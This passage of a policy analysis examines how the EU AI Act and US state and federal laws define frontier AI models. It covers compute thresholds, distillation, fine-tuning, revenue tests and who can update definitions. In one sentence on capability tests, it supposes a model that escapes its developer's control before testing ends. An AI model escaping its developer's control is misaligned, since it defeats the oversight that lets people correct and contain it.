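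The duties apply to models placed on the EU market. Recital 97 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) exempts a company's own model if it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines accordingly treat a model as placed on the market if its internal use is essential to such a product or affects people's rights. A model that writes most of the code for the next commercial model might count as essential to a product, or it might count as part of research, which the Act largely exempts. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out four readings of the Act that would cover internal use and tests them against likely objections. The research exception is among the most complex of these objections. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation that published the memo, accepts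 that some uncertainty remains for general-purpose models. This uncertainty affects the higher tier most, because the most capable models may be used internally for months before release.

Nobody had settled how to recognise "the most advanced models" without counting FLOP, either. Article 51 calls for suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, and provides for the Commission to add to them through delegated acts. Until it does, a provider trying to rebut the presumption has to choose its own evidence and guess how much will be enough.

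A court can easily apply a fixed threshold once someone has established the figure, but that figure depends on what developers report. In November 2026 three civil society groups, joined by Stuart Russell and other researchers, wrote to EU leaders that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises their request that the EU build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

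The EU has since amended the Act without moving these boundaries. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) mainly simplified the law's implementation and postponed deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 51*, consolidated to 27 July 2026, still sets the presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* lists the Commission's guidelines up to July 2026 and includes only the July 2025 version for general-purpose models.

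### Was the late definition delay or learning?

Lawmakers learned a good deal between 2021 and 2023, as their treatment of speech transcription shows. The Council's 2022 definition named speech recognition as a generally applicable function, so it would have covered a model that only transcribes speech. The final definition excludes that model but covers a chatbot that can do many different tasks. If lawmakers had fixed the term before they saw people use ChatGPT, they would probably have regulated the wrong group, and they would have had no higher tier.

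The opponents of the 2023 rules also openly disputed who should have duties, rather than seeking ever more precise terms. France, Germany and Italy said they did not want binding duties and offered an alternative. The companies said they wanted the burden to fall on their customers. This dispute took up much of the autumn.

The 19 months between the political deal and the guidelines are harder to excuse. By December 2023 the negotiators had agreed on "significant generality", and the recital on a billion parameters already suggested a numerical threshold. The Commission needed time for research and was also writing a code of practice. But the final threshold rests on simple calculations about eight models, and nothing obvious prevented the Commission from publishing a provisional figure in 2024. When it did publish one, 10^22, it found within three months that the figure was too low for its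 purposes. Companies got two weeks to read the final version, although the year without fines made that less of a problem.

Even so, the Council's original plan could easily have been slower. If the Act had entered into force in August 2024 with that plan in it, the Commission would have had until February 2026 just to specify the duties. Because Parliament insisted on writing the duties into the law, they applied from August 2025, with a still-rough definition that developers could start to use.

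## What happened to compute thresholds once they were written down?

Compute thresholds are a good test of fixing a definition early, because drafters chose a figure before any model on the market had reached it and then kept it. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the figure at 10^26 operations. Three US states have since written it into statutes, and a bill in Congress would do the same nationally.

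### Why drafters chose compute

Models tend to become more capable as developers train them with more compute, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. Curl's *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025) says the 10^26 threshold reflects this pattern. Capability also tends to rise with the number of parameters and the amount of training data. *Legal Considerations* reports that many experts think compute is the most reliable of the three measures, partly because it correlates most closely with performance and is difficult to manipulate. To make a training run look smaller than it was, a developer would have to falsify its records of chips, running time and electricity, which takes much more effort than making a model look weak on a benchmark.

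Developers can estimate compute before they start training. California's legislature wrote this quality into SB 53. When the California Department of Technology reviews the statute's definitions, it must aim for tests that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before they train or release a model.

The most capable models of the time had used about 5 × 10^25 operations or fewer, so a model above the 10^26 threshold would have used at least twice as much compute as anything regulators had seen. *Legal Considerations* gives this as part of the reason for the threshold. The threshold also exempted every product then on sale, which presumably made it easier for companies to accept.

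### A temporary figure becomes permanent

The Department of Commerce was meant to update the executive order's provisional compute threshold regularly, but it never replaced the figure. Eight months after President Trump revoked the order, California adopted a statute, SB 53, which DLA Piper (2025) notes uses the same threshold.

Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with the same compute figure, partly because he thought focusing on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. SB 53 is open to the same objection, but its duties are lighter. Developers must mainly publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) calls a "very light-touch approach". Lighter duties reduce the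 burden on firms covered by mistake, but they do not address dangerous models that the definition misses.

The drafters also narrowed SB 53 to satisfy its opponents. They raised the revenue above which the heavier duties apply from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold.

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to JD Supra. It also covered smaller models that a developer had trained on a frontier model's outputs, if the compute cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law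 Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that in March 2026 she signed amendments removing both the minimum cost and the clause on smaller models. The minimum cost was already specific, but the clause was less so because somebody would have had to judge whether the smaller model's capabilities were similar to the larger one's. New York gave up some coverage in exchange for a clearer boundary and the same wording as California.

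Illinois followed on 6 July 2026 with a law that also requires annual independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). In Congress, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026).

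| Text | Models covered | Company test for heavier duties |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Above 10^26, or above 10^23 if trained mainly on biological sequences | None |
| California SB 53 (2025) | Foundation models above 10^26, counting later modifications | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act, as signed (2025) | Above 10^26 and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | More than $5 million spent on one frontier model and $100 million in total |
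| New York RAISE Act, as amended (2026) | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Same as California | Same as California |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill, 2026) | Same compute test as California | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development; a higher tier starts at $5 billion and $10 billion |

The states dropped the executive order's separate threshold for biological models, so Newsom's warning about small, specialised models applies more strongly to California's SB 53, which he signed, than to the order it borrowed from. A model trained on genetic sequences with 10^24 operations used ten times the order's limit. It would need more than 100 times as much compute to reach SB 53's threshold, even though the law lists help in making biological weapons among its first risks.

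The state definitions are also less fixed than they look, because a model must be a "foundation model" as well as meet the compute threshold. The states define that term much as the European Parliament did in 2023, by the breadth of a model's data and uses. A chatbot easily qualifies, but someone would have to judge whether a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) imports the 2020 federal definition of AI, so its exact figure depends on a definition that omits generated text and images.

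### More models above the threshold

According to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, the first model above 10^26 operations was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. President Trump had revoked the executive order a month earlier, so no released model crossed its general threshold while it was in force. However, the order's reporting duties also covered models in development, so they may have applied to training runs under way before the revocation.

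Most counts of models above each threshold come from Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates how much compute developers use. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, cites its figures from 2025, when at least 30 models had crossed 10^25 by June and only a handful were thought to have crossed 10^26. Epoch AI projected roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and 239 by 2030. That is about eight times as many in three years, or a doubling every year:

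30 × 2^3 = 240

The projection for 2030 also includes 357 models above 10^25. About two-thirds of the models above the EU's threshold would also be above the American one, so the tenfold difference between the thresholds would matter much less than it did in 2025. These projections were made before SB 53 passed. Even the counts of existing models are partly estimates, because developers do not always disclose their compute.

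Far fewer models are "frontier" in the ordinary sense of the word. Sexton listed seven in May 2026. Maldonado argues that a definition meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover a couple of hundred, and calls the cost to developers of harmless models a "compliance tax".

The compliance burden is lower than one might expect from the number of covered models, because a company with 20 of them can write one risk framework for all. Under SB 53, a developer with revenue below the limit doesn't have to write a framework, but it must report serious incidents and publish a short report for each release. That report gives facts such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and an existing model card can serve as the report. Covering too many models would be a bigger problem if a legislature later attached heavier duties to the same definition, or if regulators had to read 200 reports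 to find the five that mattered.

### Capable models below the threshold

Over time the threshold also misses models as capable as those it was meant for. Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less compute, such as better data and better architectures. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a capability that would have taken 10^26 operations in 2023 takes:

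C = 10^26 ÷ g^t

Suppose that efficiency triples every year. By 2026 the same capability takes about 3.7 × 10^24 operations:

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

A developer could train 27 such models with the compute that a single one would have required in 2023, and none would count as a frontier model under California law. The result depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient, which is hard to measure because it differs between tasks and developers keep many of their methods secret.

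| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute needed in 2026 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Triples | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.1 years |
| Grows fivefold | 8 × 10^23 | 1.4 years |

If a law is aimed at a fixed level of capability, the threshold would be eight times too high by 2026, even at the slowest of these rates.

A law aimed at the most advanced models needs the opposite correction: its threshold must rise. The California committee's analysis cites a projection that some models in 2026 would use about 100 times as much training compute as models in 2023. If the largest run in 2023 used 5 × 10^25 operations, the largest in 2026 would use 5 × 10^27. Keeping the threshold at twice the largest run, as it was in 2023, would raise it to 10^28. A threshold that followed the 2023 level of capability would instead be 3.7 × 10^24. These thresholds differ by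 a factor of about 2,700, so a single number cannot track both the most advanced models and a fixed level of capability.

California mostly chose the first purpose. In the findings of *SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature describes a need to track the frontier without burdening smaller companies behind it. It also concedes that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. California's choice is defensible for a first law, but the harms that SB 53 counts as catastrophic, such as more than 50 deaths in one incident, do not change as the frontier moves.

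The FRONTIER Act would have an official in the Department of Commerce set the thresholds to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking account of advances in efficiency. But the official could only raise the thresholds. If efficiency gains made a model dangerous at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold, the official would have no power to lower the threshold to cover it.

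### What the count leaves out

Distillation widens the gap between compute and capability further. A developer trains a large "teacher" model, has it produce a great many answers, and trains a smaller "student" to imitate them. The student avoids much of the trial and error that the teacher went through. Suppose that the teacher took 2 × 10^26 operations and that the student has 30 billion parameters and learns from 10 trillion tokens:

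C = 6 × (3 × 10^10) × 10^13 = 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP

Training the student took less than a hundredth of the teacher's compute, but the student may match the teacher on many tasks. The state definitions count compute from the original training run and from later modifications to a "preceding foundation model". A student is a new model with its own parameters, so the teacher's compute probably does not count. Curl suggests that California may need to count it, since a developer could otherwise train a large model and release only the student. Developers would then need to know how much compute was used to train the teacher, which may belong to a competitor.

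New York's original clause might not have covered this student either. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 operations, nearly three times what the student used. The clause would have covered the student only if the cost of producing the teacher's answers also counted.

Reinforcement learning raises a different problem, which is what compute to include in the total. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. The state laws count compute used for reinforcement learning, but their definitions do not specify whether that includes the compute used to produce the attempts.

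The answer could decide whether a model is covered. Take a model with 400 billion parameters that first learns from 20 trillion tokens of text, which requires 4.8 × 10^25 operations. During reinforcement learning it writes 80 trillion tokens of attempts, and the developer trains it on the most useful 20 trillion. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, while training on one takes about six:

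Writing the attempts: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13) = 6.4 × 10^25

Training on a quarter of them: 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25

The model's total is 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, if the compute used to write the attempts is excluded, and 1.6 × 10^26 if it is counted. Counting it fits the statutes better, since the developer could not have done the reinforcement learning without the attempts, but a company near the threshold has a good reason to argue for excluding it.

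A model can also use more compute when it answers. Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning first, or try several solutions and choose the best. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a 500-token answer takes about 10^14 operations, and one with 50,000 tokens of reasoning takes about 10^16. The second answer may be much better, but the model's training compute is the same. Maldonado therefore considers training compute a poor measure for reasoning models. This goes a little too far, because developers often teach models to reason through reinforcement learning, which does count as training compute. But a user who applies 100 times as much compute to each question may still find abilities that the developer never saw in testing.

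### Whose compute counts after fine-tuning?

The state laws add up compute across stages of training so that a developer can't train a model with 7 × 10^25 operations, train it further with another 4 × 10^25, and claim to have made two models below the threshold. How the rule applies is much less clear when a different company does the further training.

Curl gives the example of Airbnb, which extensively uses Qwen, a family of models that the Chinese company Alibaba lets others download and modify. If a Qwen model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations and Airbnb fine-tuned it for customer service, the result would be a frontier model under SB 53. According to Curl, the statute seems to count the original compute, so Airbnb might technically become a frontier developer. Because its revenue exceeds $500 million, it would then have the heavier duties too.

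However, the statute's separate definition of "frontier developer" supports the opposite conclusion. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. If Airbnb used 10^22 operations for its fine-tuning, it used a ten-thousandth of the threshold. The committee's analysis also describes a frontier developer as somebody with access to the necessary level of compute. A lawyer for the state could reply that the definition measures computing power by the "technical specifications" for a frontier model, which include the original training run. But on that reading, the words about what the person has used would add nothing, because anybody who had trained a frontier model would qualify, so the narrower reading is probably better.

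It also leaves a gap when two companies each supply part of a model's compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company trains it further with the same amount. The total of 1.2 × 10^26 makes it a frontier model, but neither company has used enough compute to be a frontier developer, so nobody would have to publish a report on it. Curl worries that companies such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, could build on downloadable models in this way and release systems near the frontier with little oversight. *More on SB 53*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the bill required a new report for a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model but didn't make clear who had to write it if an outsider modified the model.

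The other texts may differ from California's law on whether a company that fine-tunes a model must count the compute used to train the original. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's phrase about the compute the person has used. The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* omits it and refers to anybody who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". The FRONTIER Act's wording is similar to Illinois's. Without California's phrase, it is easier to argue that the original compute counts. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as one core template. They do share a threshold, but a company that fine-tunes a large model could have duties in Illinois and none in California.

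Sometimes neither regulators nor the companies building on a model can be sure whether it is above the threshold. When Curl was writing, for example, Alibaba had not disclosed how much compute it used for Qwen. Curl proposes counting a model's total compute but limiting "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, which would cover Google and leave out Airbnb. This would fix the most obvious case of over-inclusion by adding an open term, because someone would have to decide what counts as "substantial."

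### Compute as a first filter

A defender of compute thresholds can accept most of these criticisms. On this view, compute is an easy way to decide which models deserve a closer look, and was never a measure of risk. Such a filter can be useful even if it makes many mistakes.

Suppose developers release 1,000 general models in a year and a thorough evaluation costs $500,000. Evaluating all of them would cost $500 million. If a compute threshold cuts the number evaluated to 50, the evaluations cost $25 million, and applying the threshold costs almost nothing, so the saving is about $475 million. That saving would disappear if the threshold exempted even one model that an evaluation would have caught and that model did $475 million in harm.

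If the filter selects a harmless model, the evaluation will show that the model is harmless, but nobody evaluates a dangerous model that the filter misses. A filter should therefore have a low threshold, a second stage, and some way to bring in models that fall below the threshold.

The EU's system has all of these, at least on paper, but the state laws have only part of a second stage. They require large developers to set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assess their frontier models against them, so a covered model that turns out to be weak should cause its developer little trouble. Models below 10^26 operations get no second stage. Sexton points out that New York and California lack the EU's explicit power to designate such models. Exclusion by the compute threshold is therefore final in these states, even though their threshold is ten times as high as the EU's.

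The expert group that Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 agreed with earlier researchers that "a single threshold metric is inadequate" and advised lawmakers to provide ways to change the metric as well as the threshold number. SB 53's drafters later added a revenue test and a yearly review, but kept compute as the only test of whether a model is at the frontier.

### Tests of capability, company and rank

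Critics who want to replace compute thresholds usually propose testing capability directly. Maldonado wants Congress to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, to develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and to update it regularly. Such a definition would cover a distilled model that could help make a weapon and exclude a huge model that could not. It would also stay accurate as training became more efficient.

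The test's main weakness is that its results come only after training, too late for duties that should have applied during it. Legislators could still use the test to regulate release, but that would not address a model that someone stole, or that escaped its developer's control, before the test was finished. A developer that could choose its own test would also have an incentive to choose an easy one.

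Lawmakers could instead base the definition on the company. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold and covers any entity that spent at least $100 million in the past year and at least $5 million on any single model, according to the Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Many duties in these laws already concern a company's conduct, such as protecting whistleblowers and keeping model files secure. A company-based definition can cover everything a developer makes, including distilled models and models used only in-house, so a developer gains nothing by splitting one training run into two.

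But a small company can make a dangerous model, and the revenue tests in the current texts also exempt companies that spend billions but have little revenue from the stricter duties. Under SB 53, a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and no sales has only the lighter duties, however large its models are, because the test is the previous year's revenue. The FRONTIER Act adds a spending test, but a company must meet both. One that spent $8 billion on AI development in three years and earned $20 million would not even be in the bill's lower tier of large developers. If the revenue test is meant to protect companies that cannot afford compliance, spending would be a better guide, since a company that can spend $8 billion on development can pay for an audit.

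A third proposal is to define frontier models by comparison with the best models of the day, as the EU does when it defines high-impact capabilities. This keeps the category small however many models developers train. A law could also make the comparison numerical by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^26, and the law would cover a model trained with 6 × 10^26. If a competitor then finished a run of 10^28, the threshold would rise to 10^27 and the law would no longer cover the model.

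Under a relative definition, a model could leave the regulated category because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though it was just as dangerous as before. Its developer might not know that its duties had ended, because the competitor could keep its compute secret. A company planning a new model would also have to guess how large other companies' models would be. A legislature could keep dangerous models in the category by adding a fixed minimum level of capability, but it would then need the same tests that the relative definition was meant to avoid.

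## Who can change a definition after the law is passed?

An outdated definition does less harm if someone can correct it quickly. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by their theoretical speed in millions of operations per second. Ordinary commercial computers soon passed the limit. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the Clinton administration had to revise the limit repeatedly to keep the controls from hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure of speed became obsolete too, and for several years the controls did little. Someone therefore needs the power to replace the measure as well as the limit.

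The ways of changing a definition differ in speed, expertise, accountability and vulnerability to capture, which happens when officials come to serve the companies they regulate.

| Route | Speed | Expertise | Accountability | Risk of capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Months to years | Mostly borrowed from witnesses and advisers | Elected members vote on it | Companies can lobby a few key legislators |
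| EU delegated act | Preparation, then usually three to six months | Commission staff and national experts | Parliament or the Council can veto it | Companies can press the Commission not to act |
| US agency rule | Several months to several years | Specialist staff, if the agency can pay them | Courts can review it and Congress can overturn it | Companies hold much of the data, and a new president can change course |
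| Advisory report, then a statute | Usually at least a year | Depends on the adviser | Legislators decide, and can ignore the report | Companies can lobby both the adviser and the legislature |
| Formula in the statute | Immediate | Needed only when drafting | Only the original drafters can be blamed | Companies can manipulate the inputs |

### The EU's power to change its threshold

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can change the threshold that usually determines whether a general-purpose model is classed as having systemic risk. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts to amend the threshold of 10^25 operations, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can use the same procedure to update the seven criteria for designating models individually, so it could add a test of capability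 without waiting for new legislation.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission consults experts from the national governments. It then sends the act to Parliament and the Council, and either can block it within three months or extend that period by another three. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments. Neither can amend the act, so if the Commission chose 10^26 and Parliament preferred 5 × 10^25, Parliament could only accept the Commission's figure or keep the old one. Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. That power lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

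The threshold was still unchanged in July 2026. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it. In April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to an update.

The Act doesn't make it clear whether the threshold should rise or fall. Its examples of developments that could justify a change are algorithmic improvements, a reason to lower the threshold, and more efficient hardware, a reason to raise it. Raising it is probably easier to defend, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models.

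Article 51(3) also has no deadline, and the Commission is the first to judge when a change is "necessary". An earlier dispute over chemicals shows why a deadline matters. A 2012 EU law on biocides required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for identifying hormone-disrupting substances by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. Without a deadline, Sweden would have had to prove that the criteria were already overdue. Even with a deadline, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until 2017.

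Ordinary legislation can sometimes be nearly as fast as a delegated act. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, and the European Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026, less than eight months later. But once legislators reopen a law, companies and governments can ask for changes to any part of it. A delegated act under Article 51(3) can change the compute threshold, but it can't postpone the duties of hospitals or banks in return.

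### SB 1047 and the cost floor

In 2024 and 2025, California's lawmakers considered four ways to keep their definition current. The first, a capability clause in the May 2024 version of SB 1047, did not need an official to update it. The clause covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations.

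Developers would have had to make the comparison themselves, using benchmarks "commonly used" for the best models. No company released a model above 10^26 operations until February 2025, so a developer would have been comparing its model with one that nobody could test in 2024.

After critics argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators in the State Assembly replaced the capability clause with a minimum cost of $100 million. They also extended the bill to models made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From January 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have set both compute thresholds, and the original ones would have applied if it did not. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, the agency would have updated the definition every year, and a new board would have had to approve its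 regulations.

Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, describe the final bill as having no way to update its definition except for inflation. The agency's power over compute contradicts this, but the minimum cost would have made that power much weaker than it looked. Suppose that $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations. If the agency had lowered the threshold to 10^25 to catch efficient models, a model trained with 10^25 operations would have cost $10 million, so the law would still have excluded it. If computing then became half as expensive, $100 million would buy twice as much:

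2 × 10^26 operations

The minimum cost would then have excluded every newly trained model below that figure, whatever threshold the agency chose. Unless computing became more expensive, the agency could have raised the effective threshold for newly trained models but not lowered it. Only the legislature could have changed the minimum cost.

### SB 53 replaces a regulator with an adviser

The next bill, SB 53, at first gave the power to California's Attorney General. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a "large developer" would initially have been anyone who had trained a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. By January 2027, and every year after that, the Attorney General could have issued a regulation updating the definition to keep up with technology and scientific research. The original definition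 would have applied until the first regulation.

The bill also limited the Attorney General's power to change the definition, which had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier of AI. If the Attorney General found that smaller developers, or those significantly behind the frontier, might create substantial catastrophic risk, they had to report this promptly to the legislature with a proposal. Only new legislation could bring those developers under the law. These limits would have let the Attorney General correct the threshold without extending the law from a few companies to hundreds.

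Lawmakers removed the Attorney General's power in September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis lists this among several changes made "to address opposition concerns", and Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. The California Department of Technology must instead recommend changes to the legislature each year. The Governor of California (2025) presented these reviews as the law's "responsiveness" when he signed it.

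Two reasonable arguments supported the change. The Attorney General enforces SB 53 and can seek penalties, so the same office would have decided which companies the law covered and which to sue. Companies can also plan more easily when only a statute can change their duties. But the state could have avoided the first problem by giving another regulator the power to change the definitions. Under the final law, a company that dislikes a proposed definition can argue against it before the department and then lobby the legislature to ignore the department's advice.

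The Department of Technology may also lack the relevant expertise. Its existing work includes approving and overseeing the state's own information technology projects, which is different from judging how much compute a dangerous model needs. The Reason Foundation, which approves of the law's narrow scope, questions whether the department can keep the threshold up to date.

#### What the yearly review must consider

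The department reviews three definitions, and SB 53 gives each a purpose. "Frontier model" should apply to models at the frontier, "frontier developer" to developers who are themselves at the frontier, and "large frontier developer" to those with ample resources. Companies such as Airbnb might count as frontier developers if they fine-tune somebody else's model. The department could recommend excluding them because they are not at the frontier themselves.

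According to its page on the review, the California Department of Technology must consult academics, companies, open-source developers and governments, and consider similar thresholds in federal law and international standards. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align its recommendation with that definition as far as California's purposes allow. Congress could therefore influence California's definition without overriding the state's law.

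The law favours simple tests that outsiders can verify and developers can apply early, which gives compute an advantage over capability. The Assembly committee expected that the department could still recommend a capability test, because compute might stop being the best proxy for catastrophic risk. But the law's list of considerations does not explicitly include how well a definition tracks risk or how easily a company could evade it, both of which Arnold and Bernardo had urged the state's expert group to consider.

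The department collected comments until the end of May 2026 through an online form with a separate field for each definition, and held information sessions on how to submit comments. Its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the state's register of agency reports listed none as filed (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*).

A good report would still take time to change the law. If legislators passed a new definition during 2027, it would normally take effect in January 2028, 27 months after Newsom signed SB 53. The Reason Foundation writes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that required 10^26 operations at signing would require about 3.1 × 10^25 by then:

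10^26 ÷ 2^(27/16) ≈ 3.1 × 10^25

The threshold would be more than three times too high for that capability on the first day the legislature's correction applied. Legislators could act faster with an urgency bill, but that needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

The definitions may soon matter more than they did in 2025. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. On 18 November 2026, the state published recommendations for much heavier duties, including mandatory independent testing and an emergency power to shut models down. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, so lawmakers would have to define "AI company". If they attached the shutdown power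 to SB 53's definition instead, the state could not use it against a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which is below that definition's threshold.

### How far US law lets agencies go

A federal agency that wants to update a definition has to go through public comment. If the rule is economically significant, the agency may also have to wait for a White House office to review it, which typically takes several months. Agencies can skip some of these steps for "good cause". In October 2023, for example, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait before restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China. Congress can also write a shorter procedure into the statute, which would save time, but officials would hear less from people who might spot a mistake.

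Courts also limit what an agency may change. The Department of Energy won the dispute over "small electric motors" under a doctrine called *Chevron* deference, which the Supreme Court ended in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Courts now give weight to an agency's reading of a statute only as far as they find it persuasive.

The energy statute told the department to set efficiency standards for small electric motors but did not explicitly let it define the term. Congress can avoid this problem by stating that the agency may define a term. *Legal Considerations* argues that a statute telling the Commerce Department to define "dual-use foundation model" would probably survive *Loper Bright*. SB 1047's capability clause would be riskier in a federal statute. If an agency tried to help developers by publishing each year how much compute was equivalent to a 2024 model, a company could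 argue that Congress had never authorised the agency to set those figures.

When an agency applies an old definition to a new product, it may not know for years whether the courts will accept its reading. In June 2024, the Supreme Court rejected a federal rule that classed rifles fitted with bump stocks (devices that allow rapid fire) as machine guns, about five years after the agency issued it. In March 2025, the Court upheld a rule that the same agency had issued about three years earlier, which treated some kits for assembling guns at home as firearms. In both cases, the Court compared the product with Congress's words and did not defer to the agency.

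#### Major questions and broad delegations

Explicit authority may not be enough if an agency uses it for something Congress did not clearly foresee. Under the major questions doctrine, courts accept an agency's claim to power over a matter of great economic or political significance only if Congress has clearly authorised it. The Supreme Court first named the doctrine in a majority opinion in 2022, when it rejected a federal plan to reduce carbon dioxide emissions from power stations.

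*Legal Considerations* describes a hypothetical case in which Congress creates a licensing system for frontier models and lets the Commerce Department update the "technical conditions" that define them. The department uses a compute threshold for ten years. Then a new kind of AI reaches the highest levels of capability with little compute, and the department adds a capability test. A court could decide that Congress had authorised changes to a technical number but not a licensing system for a new part of the economy, which would stop the department from adapting the definition when it most needed to.

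Supreme Court justices disagree about how much to rely on the major questions doctrine. In February 2026 they ruled, by six votes to three, that an emergency-powers law did not allow President Trump to impose tariffs. Three of the six relied partly on the doctrine, while the other three thought ordinary interpretation was enough. A drafter can't safely assume that either group's approach will decide a future case on AI.

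Congress also may not delegate its legislative power to an agency. This limit, called the nondelegation doctrine, has been easy to meet because a statute needs only to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down statutes only twice, both times in 1935. In 2019 Justice Neil Gorsuch proposed a stricter test, under which Congress would make the policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. But in June 2025 the Court applied the "intelligible principle" test again and upheld a law that let a regulator collect whatever was "sufficient" to fund a telecommunications subsidy. A statute that told an agency to keep a definition focused on the most capable models would probably pass this test easily.

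These limits apply to federal agencies. California has its own rule, which mainly requires the legislature to settle the basic policy and give adequate direction. The July version of SB 53 had a good chance of meeting that rule, and the state did not need to replace regulation with an advisory report to satisfy the federal doctrines.

### Writing a power that officials can use

According to Arnold and Bernardo, legislators are reluctant to allow updates because they fear that companies may face sudden changes, an agency may extend the law too far, and officials may not know enough to choose well. Drafters' main tools address these fears in different ways, and most work better together.

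First, a statute should explicitly authorise an agency to change both the measure used in a definition and the numerical threshold. It could let the agency "define and update" the term using compute, tested capabilities or another measure of catastrophic risk. This wording would have helped the officials who had to regulate supercomputers after their measure became obsolete. It would also give a court less reason to find that Congress never authorised a change from compute to capability.

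A purpose clause can restrict how the agency uses that authority. Arnold and Bernardo suggest limiting updates to models that are the most advanced in at least one domain, or that substantially increase a specified risk. The phrase "in at least one domain" would let an agency add a small biological model that was ordinary in every other respect. The July version of SB 53 would have prevented this if the developer was small. A purpose clause should therefore name the harm the law is meant to reduce, or it may protect the wrong companies from an update.

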